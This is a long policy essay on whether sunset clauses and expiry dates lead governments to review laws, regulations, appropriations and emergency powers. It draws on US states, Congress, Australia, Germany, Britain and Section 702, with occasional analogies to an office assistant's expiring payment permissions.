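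Several states decided that sunset review wasn't worth doing. By 2010 Mississippi, New Hampshire, North Carolina, South Carolina and Wyoming had repealed their sunset laws, and Rhode Island had stopped using its own. Florida followed in 2011. One reason was the workload, since a single review can take several hundred to several thousand hours. O. H. Harris, a Texas senator who had served twice on the state's sunset commission, introduced a bill to abolish it, arguing that it had outlived its usefulness.

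His reason may apply to reviews generally. The first time reviewers go through a list of old agencies, they find some obvious ones to remove. The second time they find fewer, and the surviving agencies know what reviewers want to hear. A summary published by the Archbridge Institute, a think tank, describes the decline of state sunset laws this way. Early reviews cleared a backlog, agencies learned how to get through the process, and it became routine. Some states replaced sunset reviews with ordinary performance audits.

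The Texas figures don't fit this explanation well. Texas ended 14 of the 79 bodies it reviewed between 2006 and 2013, or 18 percent, which is no lower than its long-run rate if mergers count as endings. Texas also has specialised staff for these reviews, while Baugus and Bose found that most states give the job to their auditors or to general legislative offices. Reviewers who have other work to do may well lose energy for the task while there are still bad agencies left.

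Another test of sunset laws is whether states that have them spend less. Baugus and Bose report that Jonathan Waller's 2009 doctoral dissertation found slightly lower spending in states with sunset laws, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Baugus and Bose suggest that the states that adopted the laws may have been wasteful ones, and that the laws then brought their spending down to the level of the rest. That is possible, but a comparison of spending levels can't distinguish it from the simpler explanation that the laws had no effect.

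A third possibility is that the savings may be real but too small to detect in a state's total spending. The $1.1 billion that Texas claims, spread over 40 years and roughly 30 million people, comes to about a dollar per person per year. Waller's test could rule out large savings but not savings of that size.

### Did sunset laws make states 27 percent richer?

*An Iridescent Sunset*, by Ryan Quandt and Tanner Jones, appeared in the *Journal of Regulatory Economics* in 2025. In a summary for the Archbridge Institute, Quandt reports that adopting sunset provisions was associated with a rise in real GDP per head of about 27 percent, or roughly $9,000, within ten years, with most of the gain in the first five.

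They used about 60 years of data on the American states and two statistical methods. The first, difference-in-differences, compares how much states changed after adopting a law with how much other states changed over the same years. Suppose income per head rises from $33,000 to $43,000 over a decade in a state that adopts the law, and from $33,000 to $38,000 in similar states without it. The adopter gained $10,000 and the others $5,000, so the estimated effect of the law is the extra $5,000. This estimate is right only if the adopter would also have gained $5,000 without the law, an assumption known as parallel trends. If the adopter also struck oil during that decade, the estimate would wrongly include the extra income from the oil.

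The second method, synthetic control, examines one adopting state at a time. It builds a weighted mix of other states whose combined income closely tracked that state's before the law, then measures how far the two diverge afterwards. Its data requirements are stricter because the mix has to match the state's earlier history.

There are several reasons to doubt the 27 percent figure, starting with its size. A gain of 27 percent over ten years requires 2.4 percentage points of extra growth every year. American income per head has grown by around 2 percent a year over the long run, so a sunset law would have more than doubled the growth rate for a decade. Almost no economic policy has effects that large, and these laws mostly required reviews of licensing boards and small agencies.

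*Sunset and Cost Benefit Analysis Reforms in the State Regulatory Process*, a paper from Quandt's employer, the Cicero Institute, argues for sunset reforms. It quotes an estimate that the American economy would have been about 25 percent larger by 2012 if regulation had stayed at its 1980 level. That is already a bold estimate of what regulation costs, and it assumes a 32-year freeze. The sunset study attributes a slightly larger gain, within ten years, to periodic reviews.

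The size of the estimate also varies widely. *An Iridescent Sunset* (Quandt and Jones, 2026) reports a gain of $14,000, or 59.8 percent, in the abstract filed with its data. The Cicero Institute's *New Research* gives a range of roughly 27 to 60 percent. The low and high figures are different results, since $9,000 is 27 percent of about $33,000 and $14,000 is 59.8 percent of about $23,000. Reasonable-looking choices about method more than double the estimate, so neither version deserves much confidence.

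Their checks weaken the result further. Quandt reports that some groups of adopting states showed small or negative effects. When he and Jones dropped states that had no good match, the average effect became "meaningfully smaller", and he concludes that a subset of states drives the largest estimates. Using synthetic control, Quandt and Jones found a robust gain only in Tennessee, of about $3,000 per person. The Cicero Institute connects that gain with a 1991 law under which Tennessee's regulations expire, so the gain is of little help in judging reviews of agencies.

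States with and without sunset laws are hard to compare cleanly because so many states adopted the laws at around the same time. About 35 had done so by 1982, most within about six years of each other. That leaves perhaps 15 states for comparison, and Baugus and Bose list only three, Iowa, Massachusetts and North Dakota, that never had a sunset law. Texas adopted its law in 1977, shortly before a jump in oil prices enriched the oil-producing states. Such a boom would produce a large early gain that later faded, the same pattern Quandt and Jones attribute to clearing out bad agencies. Massachusetts, which never had a sunset law, is one of the richest states in the country.

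A defender of the study could reply that the benefits need not appear in state budgets. Ending a pointless licence lets more people work and more firms compete, which could be worth much more than the salaries of the board. *Analyzing the Effectiveness of State Regulatory Review*, a comparison of all 50 states published in *Public Finance Review*, offers some support for the first step in this argument. It found that sunset provisions did more than other forms of review to reduce the amount of state regulation. But this is far from showing a gain of $9,000 per person, which would require evidence about particular licences and industries.

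Quandt and Jones both work for organisations with an interest in the subject. Quandt is chief economist at the Cicero Institute, which campaigns for sunset laws, and Jones works at a company called Vulcan Technologies. That doesn't make the study wrong, and they deserve credit for publishing their data and code so anyone can rerun the analysis, and for reporting results that count against them. Quandt's practical conclusion is that sunset laws help only if the expiry is credible and the review serious. That is sensible and more cautious than the headline figure, though the Texas record supports it better than the GDP estimates do.

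### Federal programmes that expire and keep their funding

Congress normally funds a programme in two steps. One law authorizes it, and another, usually passed each year, appropriates the money. Some authorizing laws create an agency and give it powers, and these generally have no end date. Others, called authorizations of appropriations, give the committees in charge of spending guidance on how much Congress intends a programme to receive, often for a limited number of years.

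When one of these limited authorizations expires, the law that created the programme remains in force, and Congress can still appropriate money for it, and usually does. House and Senate rules may allow a member to object to spending without a current authorization, but both chambers have often waived or suspended those rules, so the expiry almost never stops a programme.

Congress often funds programmes whose authorization has expired. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which gives Congress budget estimates, counts these authorizations each year in *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations*. In its final report for 2026, published in August, CBO identified 1,447 authorizations that had expired before the year began. It could link 512 of them to $494 billion in appropriations for 2026. Another 308 authorizations were due to expire before the end of the year.

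| Fiscal year | Expired authorizations | Linked to funding | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,118 | 422 | $461 billion |
| 2023 | 1,108 | 428 | $510 billion |
| 2024 | 1,264 | 491 | $516 billion |
| 2026 | 1,447 | 512 | $494 billion |

The figures for earlier years come from CBO's report for 2022, *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2023* and *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2024*. The number of expired authorizations has risen by 29 percent since 2022, while the related appropriations have stayed near half a trillion dollars. CBO warns against reading much into small changes, because its analysts must judge what counts as a separate authorization and which appropriation belongs to it.

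Some of the programmes behind the other 935 authorizations in 2026 may have continued, and these figures don't show how many stopped. CBO counts an appropriation only when the text or history of the law clearly connects it with the authorization, and agencies may have other money for the same purpose.

In 2024, 49 percent of the expired authorizations had been out of date for at least ten years, and the oldest had expired in 1980. Of the $516 billion in spending, nearly two-thirds, or $320 billion, went to activities whose authorizations had expired more than a decade earlier. Twenty-four laws accounted for $470 billion of the total, so Congress could review most of the spending by reconsidering only those laws, but it has not done so.

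The spending limits in the expired laws clearly no longer restrain Congress either. Where those laws specified an amount, the amounts for their last valid year totalled $101 billion. In 2024 Congress appropriated $395 billion to the same group of programmes. Inflation and growth over several decades explain some of the difference.

Critics call programs that keep getting money after their authorization expires "zombie programs". RealClearInvestigations' *Waste of the Day* (2026) gives the example of the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, which distributed federal money to public radio and television stations. Its authorization expired in 1996, but it kept receiving funds for almost three decades. It voted to shut itself down in January 2026 because Congress had taken back its funding the previous summer.

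The zombie label is a little unfair, because Congress did vote on the money for these programmes. Most appropriations last only a year, so in that sense nearly every programme has a sunset clause and loses its funding unless Congress votes again. But the vote rarely concerns the programme itself. RealClearInvestigations notes that the funding sits inside spending packages with thousands of pages. A member who doubts the value of one item has to accept it or vote against the whole package and risk closing much of the government, so a yes vote is almost no evidence of what the member thinks of that item.

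Even the yearly vote on funding often comes late. The Congressional Budget Office has estimated the cost of a stopgap bill that would extend 2026 appropriations to 11 December 2026, ten weeks into the next fiscal year. A stopgap generally keeps programmes running at about the previous level, so last year's decision becomes this year's default without anyone justifying it again.

Congress does renew some authorizations on time. Those due to expire during 2024 covered $892 billion, most of it for defence, which Congress has historically reauthorized every year. Under the same rules, legislators can evidently meet a deadline when the committee in charge treats the annual bill as its main business. Elsewhere, a committee that misses the deadline loses little beyond its chance to shape the programme, because the programme still gets its money.

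The office agent would be in a similar position if its owner's permission to pay the supplier expired but the bank kept honouring the payments. The owner could see in her list of rules that the permission had ended in March and believe that she had a safeguard. The expiry date would stop the payments only if the agent's access to the account ended with it.

### Flood insurance and the short-term extension

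Attaching serious consequences to expiry does not guarantee a review either. The National Flood Insurance Program, through which the federal government insures homes and businesses against floods, cannot sell new policies or renew old ones when its authority lapses. Home sales in flood zones then stall, because many buyers need a policy to get a mortgage.

The US National Flood Insurance Program's last multi-year term ended in September 2017. Congress has since extended it more than thirty times, for periods from a few days to a year, and has let it lapse several times. None of the extensions settled members' long-running disagreements about how closely premiums should follow flood risk and what to do about the programme's debts.

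Each extension made sense when Congress passed it. A lapse would hurt house buyers within days, while a reform would raise some owners' premiums and take months to negotiate. Extending the existing programme for a few more weeks carried almost no political risk. At the next deadline, Congress faced the same choice and made the same decision. The short extensions also left little time to prepare an alternative, and Congress passed most of them as part of larger spending bills.

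Texas avoids some of this by gathering the evidence before the deadline. By the time legislators vote on an agency, they have a published report, a record of the hearing and a bill containing the proposed changes, so voting for reform takes hardly more effort than voting to leave the agency alone. In contrast, when Congress faces another flood insurance deadline, it has a one-line extension ready to pass but no agreement on reforms.

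## Does automatic repeal clear out old regulations?

Automatic repeal clears out old regulations, especially the first time a government works through a backlog. It works least well on long, heavily used regulations, because ministers can plausibly say that replacing them would cost too much. Both patterns appeared in Australia, where most national regulations expire after ten years.

### Australia's ten-year rule

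Australian ministers and agencies make many rules under powers delegated by Parliament. These rules, called legislative instruments, include regulations, codes and standards. Under a 2003 law, an instrument normally ends on the first 1 April or 1 October on or after the tenth anniversary of its registration. Four Australian states already had such schemes, with shorter periods. *Is 'Sunsetting' Limping Off into the Sunset?* quotes the government's explanation that it chose ten years because a shorter period would take more resources.

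The process starts about 18 months before the expiry date, when the Attorney-General must give both houses of Parliament a list of the instruments due to end. The responsible agency then reviews each one. The instrument may lapse, the agency may remake it with or without changes, or in some cases either house may vote to keep it in force (Ramesh, 2018, *Bills Digest No. 11, 2018–19*).

Remaking a regulation takes more work than extending it. The Federal Register of Legislation's *Repeal, Disallowance and Sunsetting* explains that an agency must generally follow the same basic rules on consultation and impact assessment as for a new instrument. Either house of the Australian Parliament can then usually cancel the replacement, which is called disallowance. Amending the old text doesn't reset its expiry date, so an agency can't postpone a regulation's expiry by making small edits.

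An official review in 2017 counted what had happened to the 2,024 instruments on the lists up to 15 May that year:

| Outcome | Instruments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Lapsed on the expiry date | 413 | 20% |
| Actively repealed | 340 | 17% |
| Replaced | 462 | 23% |
| None of these | 809 | 40% |

Thirty-seven percent of the listed instruments were not replaced. Some of the 809 in the last row may not have reached their expiry dates yet, since the lists run so far ahead. The 462 replacements are harder to interpret, because the total doesn't separate new policies from old text under a new date, or show how many replacements merged several instruments into one.

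The review covered a period when redundant instruments were unusually easy to find. Ramesh notes that instruments made before 1930 were not due to expire until 1 April 2015, so agencies were working through a backlog built up over decades. The next round should find fewer redundant instruments, as happened with agency reviews in several American states. The government can also repeal redundant instruments in bulk before they expire. Still, many of these instruments had survived for decades until a deadline approached, which is some evidence that the deadline helped.

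### Remade at the last minute

From 2013 to 2018, Argument was legal adviser to the Senate committee that scrutinises delegated legislation, and he saw many agencies leave the work too late. Apart from the migration rules, his worst example is a safety code for the shipping industry, which was more than 200 pages long and due to expire on 1 April 2017. On 23 March, the employment minister remade the code for two years without changing its content, so that a working group could finish reviewing it.

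The code was legally a new instrument but in practice a short-term extension. Its explanatory statement was two pages long. When the Senate committee asked how readers could find other documents that the code relied on, the minister replied that the industry had had 17 years to locate them and declined to add to the statement. The committee repeated its expectations and closed the matter.

The Attorney-General's Department, which runs the scheme, did little better with its own directions on government legal work. They were due to expire in April 2016, but the Attorney-General deferred that for a year because a review was under way. The law did not allow a second deferral, so he made new directions on 29 March 2017, three days before the old ones would have ended. The department said it expected to update them again once the government had considered the review.

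Departments sometimes use a delay to do the work. The Attorney-General also deferred the expiry of the Copyright Regulations by a year, to April 2018. The communications department used the time to publish a draft, consult many people and respond to their concerns, and it registered the new regulations more than three months early. The old ones were about 135 pages long, so a real review of a fairly long regulation was evidently possible.

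Preparation may explain part of the difference. Argument found that the government's drafting office did not offer training on expiry across the public service until 2016–17, about 13 years after Parliament passed the law. In October 2017 the law firm Maddocks was still warning agencies, in *Don't let the sunset on your legislative instruments* (2017), that they could easily miss the deadlines. The 2018 bill that Ramesh describes proposed to let the Attorney-General defer an expiry for up to 24 months instead of 12. The extra time would help an agency that has begun its review, but an agency that hasn't could just start later.

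### How the Migration Regulations escaped

Australia's Migration Regulations 1994 determine who can get a visa, what conditions it carries and when it ends. They were due to expire on 1 October 2018. In late 2016 the government added a clause requiring a review every ten years, and less than a month later it exempted the regulations from expiry. The review clause did not require anyone to publish the review, report it to Parliament or change the regulations.

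The government gave no justification for the exemption in the documents that accompanied it. The Senate committee spent most of 2017 asking for one, and Australian Parliament's *Monitor 9/17* (2017) still lists the exemption among matters that needed further explanation. In a letter that July the immigration minister, Peter Dutton, gave his main reasons:

- Remaking the regulations would cost a great deal and do little to cut red tape or make the law clearer.
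- Millions of people held or wanted visas that depended on them. New regulations would need complicated transitional provisions and would leave applicants, sponsors and employers uncertain.
- The regulations were already up to date. The government amended them several times a year, and Parliament could disallow each amendment.
- Officials had gone through every provision in 2012–13, sorting each into "still required", "possibly redundant" or "redundant".

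Argument replied that almost any agency with complicated rules could say the same. He also thought the reasons contradicted each other, because if regular amendment had kept the regulations up to date, reviewing and remaking them should have taken little work.

He is right about the cost of reviewing the policy, but remaking the regulations involves other costs. Even if the policy stayed the same, every undecided application and existing visa would have to be connected to the new text. His own comparison with the Civil Aviation Safety Regulations supports the minister's case. Argument suggests that a rewrite of those regulations, meant to take two years, was still going on more than 20 years later and had cost millions of dollars in drafting alone.

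Frequent amendment can leave a text current but still very hard to use. Argument points to the schedule of visa criteria, which is so deeply nested that the drafters had to use sub-subparagraphs in at least six places, a level that Australian laws rarely reach. Someone who amends one visa class has no reason to reorganise the rest. The Senate committee later said of company law that scrutiny of separate amendments was no substitute for periodic oversight of the whole instrument.

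The committee had given notice of motions to disallow both changes, but it withdrew them and recorded its disagreement. In August 2017, before the official review of the scheme had reported, the Attorney-General exempted another 17 sets of regulations. These included the Corporations Regulations, which were also long and, according to the government, also constantly revised. Workplace relations and work safety regulations followed in 2019.

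Ministers can make exemptions without a new law. The 2003 law listed about 50 types of exempt instrument and let regulations add more. Regulations exempted six further classes at first, and 58 by the time the government replaced them. Since 2016 the main list has also been in a regulation, which the government can amend without passing a bill. Argument counted almost 100 particular entries in it in about 2019. By January 2026 the Federal Register of Legislation's *Legislation (Exemptions and Other Matters) Regulation 2015* (2026) had 112, along with seven broad classes. Some entries cover small matters, such as flags and the use of the word "Anzac", but others cover medicines, pensions, patents and consumer protection. The regulation doesn't exempt itself and would normally have expired on 1 October 2025, so someone presumably extended it too.

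Large regulations are not always exempted, as the copyright example shows. But they are the most expensive to remake and the most disruptive to lose, so the agencies responsible for them have the strongest case for an exemption. They are also likely to contain the most obsolete material. When a government counts instruments, a forgotten two-page order counts as much as the Migration Regulations, so the government may report good progress while leaving its most important rules unchanged.

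A later statutory review, the Attorney-General's Department's *2021-2022 Review of the Legislation Act 2003*, was more positive than Argument had been. It concluded that the law still met its objectives and remained fit for purpose, but it was assessing the whole system for managing legislation, of which expiry is only one part.

### Germany's experiment with expiry dates on whole bodies of law

Some German states went further than Australia and put expiry dates on statutes as well as regulations. In *Sunset Legislation als Instrument der besseren Rechtsetzung*, Veit and Jantz (2011) examined experience with sunset and review clauses in the United States, Australia, Switzerland and Germany, and asked whether such clauses were effective.

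General time limits were rare in the nine countries that Wegrich and colleagues compared, but by 2005 some German states had adopted a standard five-year limit. North Rhine-Westphalia, the most populous state, made the largest change. It passed five acts in 2004 and 2005 to make all its law subject, in principle, to expiry and continuous review. The last, GV. NRW.'s *Fünftes Gesetz zur Befristung des Landesrechts Nordrhein-Westfalen* (2005), covered law from 2001 through 2004.

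Within a few years the state was extending laws in batches. An act of October 2011, GV. NRW. (2011), changed "2011" to "2013" in a 1901 law on boundary stones, apparently to postpone its expiry. In Hesse, the gazette GVBl. Hessen for December 2011 lists a fourth ordinance extending and amending time-limited rules in a single policy area. Reviews may have preceded these extensions, but a batch of changed dates gives legislators little basis for reconsidering the laws themselves.

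In December 2011 North Rhine-Westphalia's cabinet took a decision that ministers later cited when they removed expiry dates altogether. A bill of June 2015, Landtag Nordrhein-Westfalen's *Achtes Gesetz zur Änderung der gesetzlichen Befristungen* (2015), shows how they used it. This was the eighth such bill for the interior ministry's laws alone, and it covered four:

- The law on how authorities formally deliver official documents dated from 2006. It was first due to expire at the end of 2010, and the state then extended it to the end of 2015. The bill made it permanent because administration could not work without it.
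- A 1966 law lets land registries avoid copying pointless charges onto newly created plots. The state had given it an expiry date only in 2011. The bill took the date out again and called the law indispensable.
- A law on the changeover to the euro had no expiry date but required a report every five years on whether it was still needed. The government delivered the report almost two months early, found that the law was needed, and proposed to abolish the reporting duty.
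- A law on the Aachen region required a single report by the end of 2014. The bill dropped that duty as obsolete and also changed the substance of the law, giving the city of Aachen more say over newly assigned tasks.

The state was evaluating the first of these laws at the time and expected results by the end of 2015. The bill proposed removing the expiry date anyway, on the reasoning that the legislature could make any necessary changes later. This defeats the purpose of a deadline, which is to have the evidence ready before the decision. The bill's summary also described its provisions as remaining time-limited, though the text removed the dates, apparently because nobody had checked a standard sentence.

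This evidence is too limited to show that the whole experiment was useless. The bill covered only laws that the ministry wanted to keep, not any that the state had let lapse. The ministry also had a good argument, since nobody seriously proposed to stop delivering official letters or recording land. Putting an expiry date on a law that the state cannot do without creates work but almost no risk that the law will lapse. The state had put dates on such laws because it treated all its laws alike, and it then spent about a decade finding out which ones should never have had them.

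*Bürokratieabbau durch Sunset-Legislation* (Freytag and Schuhmann, 2022) recommends combining evaluation with expiry across German regulation. *Mut zum Gesetz auf Zeit* (2026), from Stiftung Familienunternehmen, a German foundation that speaks for family businesses, reports that expiry has succeeded in Idaho, Virginia, South Korea and Australia for rules below the level of a statute. Australia's 2017 figures support this claim for small and forgotten instruments, but less so for the regulations that burden businesses most.

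### Tennessee's early test

Tennessee uses expiry to check new regulations. A permanent rule that an agency files in one calendar year expires on 30 June of the next unless the legislature continues it, so a new rule initially lasts about six to 18 months. The legislature typically passes a single bill that continues all of the year's rules except those it singles out. Most rules then stay in force indefinitely.

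Tennessee's system lets legislators veto new rules while the arguments are still fresh, but after only a few months there is little evidence of how a rule works. The system also doesn't bring a rule back for review 20 years later, when the reason for it may be gone. It could therefore slow the growth of regulation without removing many existing rules.

Quandt and Jones also used synthetic control and found their only robust gain in Tennessee, about $3,000 per person. Quandt concludes in *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* that expiry dates on rules can help, but only if legislators genuinely oversee the process and rules lapse by default. Tennessee meets both conditions on paper, though a bill that continues a whole year's rules at once may involve very little oversight.

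A result from one state is weak support for this argument. A test of 20 states at the usual 5 percent threshold should produce about one apparent effect by chance, even if the laws do nothing. Other events also affected Tennessee's economy around the time of its 1991 law. General Motors had opened its large Saturn car plant there in 1990, and the state reorganised its health insurance for poor people in 1994. Synthetic control can match Tennessee's income before the law, but it can't remove the effect of a factory whose output grew afterwards. Similar gains in several states that adopted the same rule in different years would be much more convincing.

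### Britain's deadline for laws nobody had counted

When Britain left the European Union, it kept thousands of EU rules in its own law so that they would not all lapse at once. In September 2022 the government introduced a bill to end most of the rules that were not in Acts of Parliament on 31 December 2023, unless ministers acted to save them. The bill also allowed ministers to postpone the date for some laws until June 2026.

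The government did not have a complete list. Its public catalogue opened in June 2022 with about 2,400 laws. By January 2023 it held more than 3,700, partly because the National Archives found many that departments had missed. The count reached nearly 5,000 by May and later passed 6,000.

Officials therefore had to find the laws as well as decide what to do with them, and searching left less time for deciding. Any law they missed would have lapsed without anyone deciding that it should. If departments had overlooked one in 20 of the 5,000 laws, 250 would have ended by accident, and people might have learned of some only when they tried to rely on them. A department short of time could have protected itself by saving every law it found, in which case many laws would have been renewed routinely.

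In May 2023 the business secretary, Kemi Badenoch, abandoned the automatic deadline. The final Act kept EU-derived laws in force unless Parliament or ministers removed them, and it listed 587, about 12 percent of those found by then, for revocation at the end of the year. Naming the laws removed the risk of ending an unknown one by mistake. Many on the list were already obsolete, such as catch limits for past fishing seasons. Britain revoked or reformed other EU laws through separate legislation.

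An owner who told her office agent to drop every standing rule on 31 December would face the same risk if some of those rules were in stored memories she had never read. The agent might drop her preference for British spelling, which would hardly matter, but also the instruction never to delete anything from the archive.

### Reviews without expiry, and expiry that depends on review

A review clause keeps rules from lapsing by accident, but agencies can neglect the reviews with little consequence. Section 610 of the US Regulatory Flexibility Act of 1980 requires federal agencies to review rules within ten years of publication if they have a significant economic impact on a substantial number of small businesses and other small entities. Congress did not define "significant economic impact" or "substantial number", so each agency largely decides which rules count. In 1999 the Government Accountability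 Office, Congress's auditor, found that agencies interpreted the requirement differently.

In January 2021, the US health department issued a final rule under which most of its regulations would expire unless it assessed them on time and, where section 610 applied, reviewed them. When it proposed the change in 2020, it said that nobody had edited 85 percent of its regulations from before 1990, and that nearly 300 references in its rules were broken. The broken references suggest that the ordinary duty to review had not kept the rules in order. Local governments and health groups sued, arguing among other things that useful protections could lapse because officials had fallen behind. The next administration postponed the rule and withdrew it in 2022, so it never took effect.

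Manns proposed in 2025 that a sunset should depend on an independent review. This addresses a weakness in both the Australian and German schemes, where the ministry that ran a rule usually also judged whether it was still needed. Wegrich and colleagues similarly called for strong government bodies outside the responsible ministry. An independent reviewer would have less reason to protect the rule, but would still need money, access to the evidence and enough time.

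It matters a great deal whether a rule expires because it failed its review or because nobody finished the review. A failed review gives a stated reason for ending the rule. If an unfinished review is enough, a good rule can lapse because of a staff shortage, and a government that dislikes the rule can end it by cutting the reviewers' funding. A safer arrangement would keep the rule in force for a short fixed period after a missed review and require the legislature to hear why the review was late. That would weaken the threat of expiry, but the reviewers' inaction would no longer decide whether the rule survives.

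President Trump's April 2025 order on energy regulation sets a much shorter timetable. It requires certain energy and environmental agencies, including the Department of Energy and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, to add expiry dates to many of their regulations. Existing regulations would expire one year after the expiry provision took effect, and new ones generally within five years. Before a regulation expires, the agency must invite public comment on its costs and benefits. The agency can then extend it repeatedly, for up to five years at a time. The order exempts permitting systems authorised by statute.

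Unlike the original British bill, the order requires agencies to identify the regulations that will expire, and it includes a request for evidence. But one year is very little time to examine decades of technical rules, and the agency that wrote a regulation also decides whether to extend it. American law normally requires an agency to give reasons and take comments before it repeals a regulation, so opponents can argue in court that a general expiry provision does not justify ending each rule.

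The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees interstate electricity and gas markets, issued a rule in October 2025 to put conditional expiry dates on some of its regulations. It used a fast procedure that lets a rule take effect without a further decision unless it draws significant adverse comments. The regulations would have a year to run after the rule took effect, so none could expire under it before late 2026.

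## Do emergency and other temporary powers end on time?

Emergency powers usually outlast their first expiry date, but some get a much more serious review than others, depending largely on who has to renew them. An American president can continue a national emergency for another year by signing a short notice, and presidents have done this for one emergency since 1979. Renewing the surveillance power in Section 702 requires a vote of Congress, and in 2026 Congress could not agree on the terms.

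### Emergencies that presidents renew themselves

Under the US National Emergencies Act, an emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. The act also requires Congress to consider every six months whether to end each emergency. PolicyRisk explains that the act itself grants no powers, but a declaration lets the president use more than 130 powers in other laws. Most declarations rely on one of these laws, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president freeze property and block financial transactions.

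The oldest emergency still in force began on 14 November 1979, when President Carter responded to the hostage crisis in Tehran by blocking Iranian government property. Iran freed the hostages on the day Ronald Reagan took office in 1981. Reagan still renewed the emergency every year, and every later president has done the same (Little, 2025).

The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2026), dated 3 November, extended the emergency into its 48th year. The notice gives two reasons: relations with Iran "have not yet normalized", and the United States is still carrying out agreements with Iran from January 1981. Carter had declared the emergency to deal with an "unusual and extraordinary threat". Abnormal relations are a much easier condition to meet than such a threat, and they could last indefinitely.

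A separate emergency over Iran dates from 1995. When the president renewed it in March, The White House (2026) gave more current reasons, including Iran's support for terrorist groups and regional aggression. The 1979 emergency may still be useful, since the 1981 agreements could depend on it. But the president did not explain what would go wrong if that emergency ended, which is what a reviewer would most need to know.

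The Brennan Center for Justice, an advocacy group, tracks what happened to each declaration. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* has 89 entries from November 1979 to the end of July 2025. By late June 2026 they had fared as follows:

| Outcome | Emergencies |
|---|---|
| A president had renewed it within the past year | 44 |
| A president had ended or replaced it | 32 |
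| It had apparently run out because nobody renewed it | 5 |
| Congress had ended it | 1 |
| No renewal or ending listed | 7 |

PolicyRisk's estimate of about 43 emergencies in force in April 2026 is close to the 44 in the first row. Twelve of those 44 had lasted 20 years or more.

Presidents have ended 32 emergencies, so renewal isn't completely automatic. Some dealt with conflicts that had subsided, such as those in Sierra Leone, Liberia and Côte d'Ivoire. In other cases, the president moved the same measures into a newer emergency. For example, a 1990 emergency over chemical and biological weapons was replaced in 1994 by a broader one that is still in effect.

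A change of president can matter more than the expiry date. On 15 January 2021 the outgoing president renewed the emergency at the southern border, and his successor ended it five days later. On 14 January 2025 another outgoing president renewed an emergency over violence in the West Bank, and his successor ended it within a week and reinstated the border emergency the same day. In both cases, conditions had hardly changed between the renewal and the ending.

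Presidents often sign several renewals together. Of the 44 emergencies, 30 shared their latest renewal date with at least one other. On 24 March 2026 the president renewed four, over South Sudan, malicious cyber activity, Russia and US trade deficits. Officials may have examined each one separately beforehand, so a shared date is only weak evidence that they didn't. Still, the practice resembles North Rhine-Westphalia's extension of laws in batches, and officials could easily reuse a reason as brief as the one for the 1979 Iran emergency.

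### What survives when an emergency measure ends

An emergency can stay in force after the president ends the measures it was meant to support. In 2003 President Bush declared an emergency to protect a development fund for Iraq and other Iraqi property. An order in 2014 ended the main provisions but left the emergency in place, and presidents have kept renewing it, most recently in May 2026. The trade emergency of April 2025 may also outlast the measures based on it. In February 2026 the president ended certain tariff actions that relied on that emergency, but he renewed it a month later.

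If an emergency stays open after its measures have ended, a president can use the powers again without declaring a new emergency and defending it in public. The office agent's owner would have a similar problem if she stopped using a supplier but kept renewing the agent's permission to pay it. The permission would have no effect until somebody sent an invoice, but the agent could then pay it without new approval.

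Conversely, a rule can expire while its content continues under another name. Presidents have declared six emergencies titled "Continuation of Export Control Regulations", the first in 1983. The ordinary export statute had lapsed, and emergency powers kept its rules in force. The latest dates from August 2001 and was still in effect nearly 25 years later. An emergency protecting Russian uranium proceeds expired in June 2013, but the president had declared another a year earlier that protected the same property.

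A late renewal may go unnoticed. According to the Brennan Center, the 1995 Iran emergency technically lapsed for two months in 2018. President Obama had renewed it for one year on 13 January 2017, shortly before leaving office, and the next renewal came on 12 March 2018. But if the year ran from the emergency's anniversary on 15 March, there was no gap. Either way, the United States kept treating the emergency as continuous.

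### Why Congress rarely ends an emergency

If Congress considered each of the 44 emergencies in force every six months, it would have to hold 88 reviews a year. Congress has ended only one of the 89 emergencies, the one for Covid-19, through a resolution that took effect in April 2023.

Few members of Congress have much reason to spend time on the other emergencies. The president can renew an emergency with just a signature, but Congress normally needs two-thirds of both houses to end one that the president wants to keep, because the president can veto the joint resolution. In 2019 Congress passed resolutions to end the border emergency, and President Trump vetoed them.

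The expiry date therefore puts almost no burden on the president, who both wants the emergency power and decides whether to renew it. If an emergency ended unless Congress voted to keep it, the president would have to persuade legislators. But Congress would then have dozens of renewals to consider and might well approve them in one bill, as Tennessee's legislature does with new regulations.

### Temporary powers in Britain, Canada and American voting law

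Britain passed temporary counter-terrorism powers in 1974 and kept them for 26 years, until a permanent law replaced them in 2000.

The *Coronavirus Act 2020* lasted a much shorter time. Parliament voted on it every six months, and it ended after two years. None of those votes stopped it early, so the votes alone can't explain why it ended on time. It may have helped that people can usually tell when a pandemic has eased, because infections and deaths fall. With terrorism, ministers can cite a year with many attacks as evidence that the powers are necessary and a year with few as evidence that they are working. If both count in favour of renewal, the number of attacks can't settle whether to renew the powers. A legislature would learn more from records of how often officials used a power, against whom, and whether something less intrusive would have worked.

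Renewal can also preserve an outdated part of a law. The Voting Rights Act, America's main law against racial discrimination in voting, used a formula to decide which places needed federal approval before changing their voting rules. In 2006 Congress renewed this system for 25 years but kept the old formula. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down the formula, 18 years before the renewal was due to end, and the approval system could no longer work without it.

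Updating the formula would presumably have been harder than extending it, because somebody would have had to choose which places to put on the new list, and those places had representatives in Congress. But a renewal that leaves an old formula unchanged may be fragile, and a 25-year term gives legislators no earlier deadline for repairing it. The office agent's owner could make the same mistake with her $500 limit if she thought carefully about whether to keep paying small invoices automatically but never checked which companies are on the supplier list.

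Canada's Parliament refused to renew two counterterrorism powers in 2007. The vote covered only those powers, so members could reject them without rejecting the rest of the country's counterterrorism law. Members of the US Congress cannot reject a power separately when its renewal is part of a large spending package.

### How Congress failed to renew Section 702

Critics of American surveillance used a deadline to win changes to the law in 2015, and one surveillance power, Section 215, lapsed in 2020. When another, Section 702, came up for renewal in April 2026, its supporters said a great deal was at stake. The government says that more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information collected under Section 702 (Michigan Public, 2026).

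Members of Congress tried repeatedly to extend the power between April and June:

| Date in 2026 | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 17 April | Five years, with revisions | Failed in the House |
| 17 April | 18 months, without changes | Failed in the House |
| 17 April | Ten days, to 30 April | Passed |
| 29 April | Three years, with new controls on FBI searches | Passed the House, 235–191 |
| End of April | About six weeks, to 12 June | Passed |
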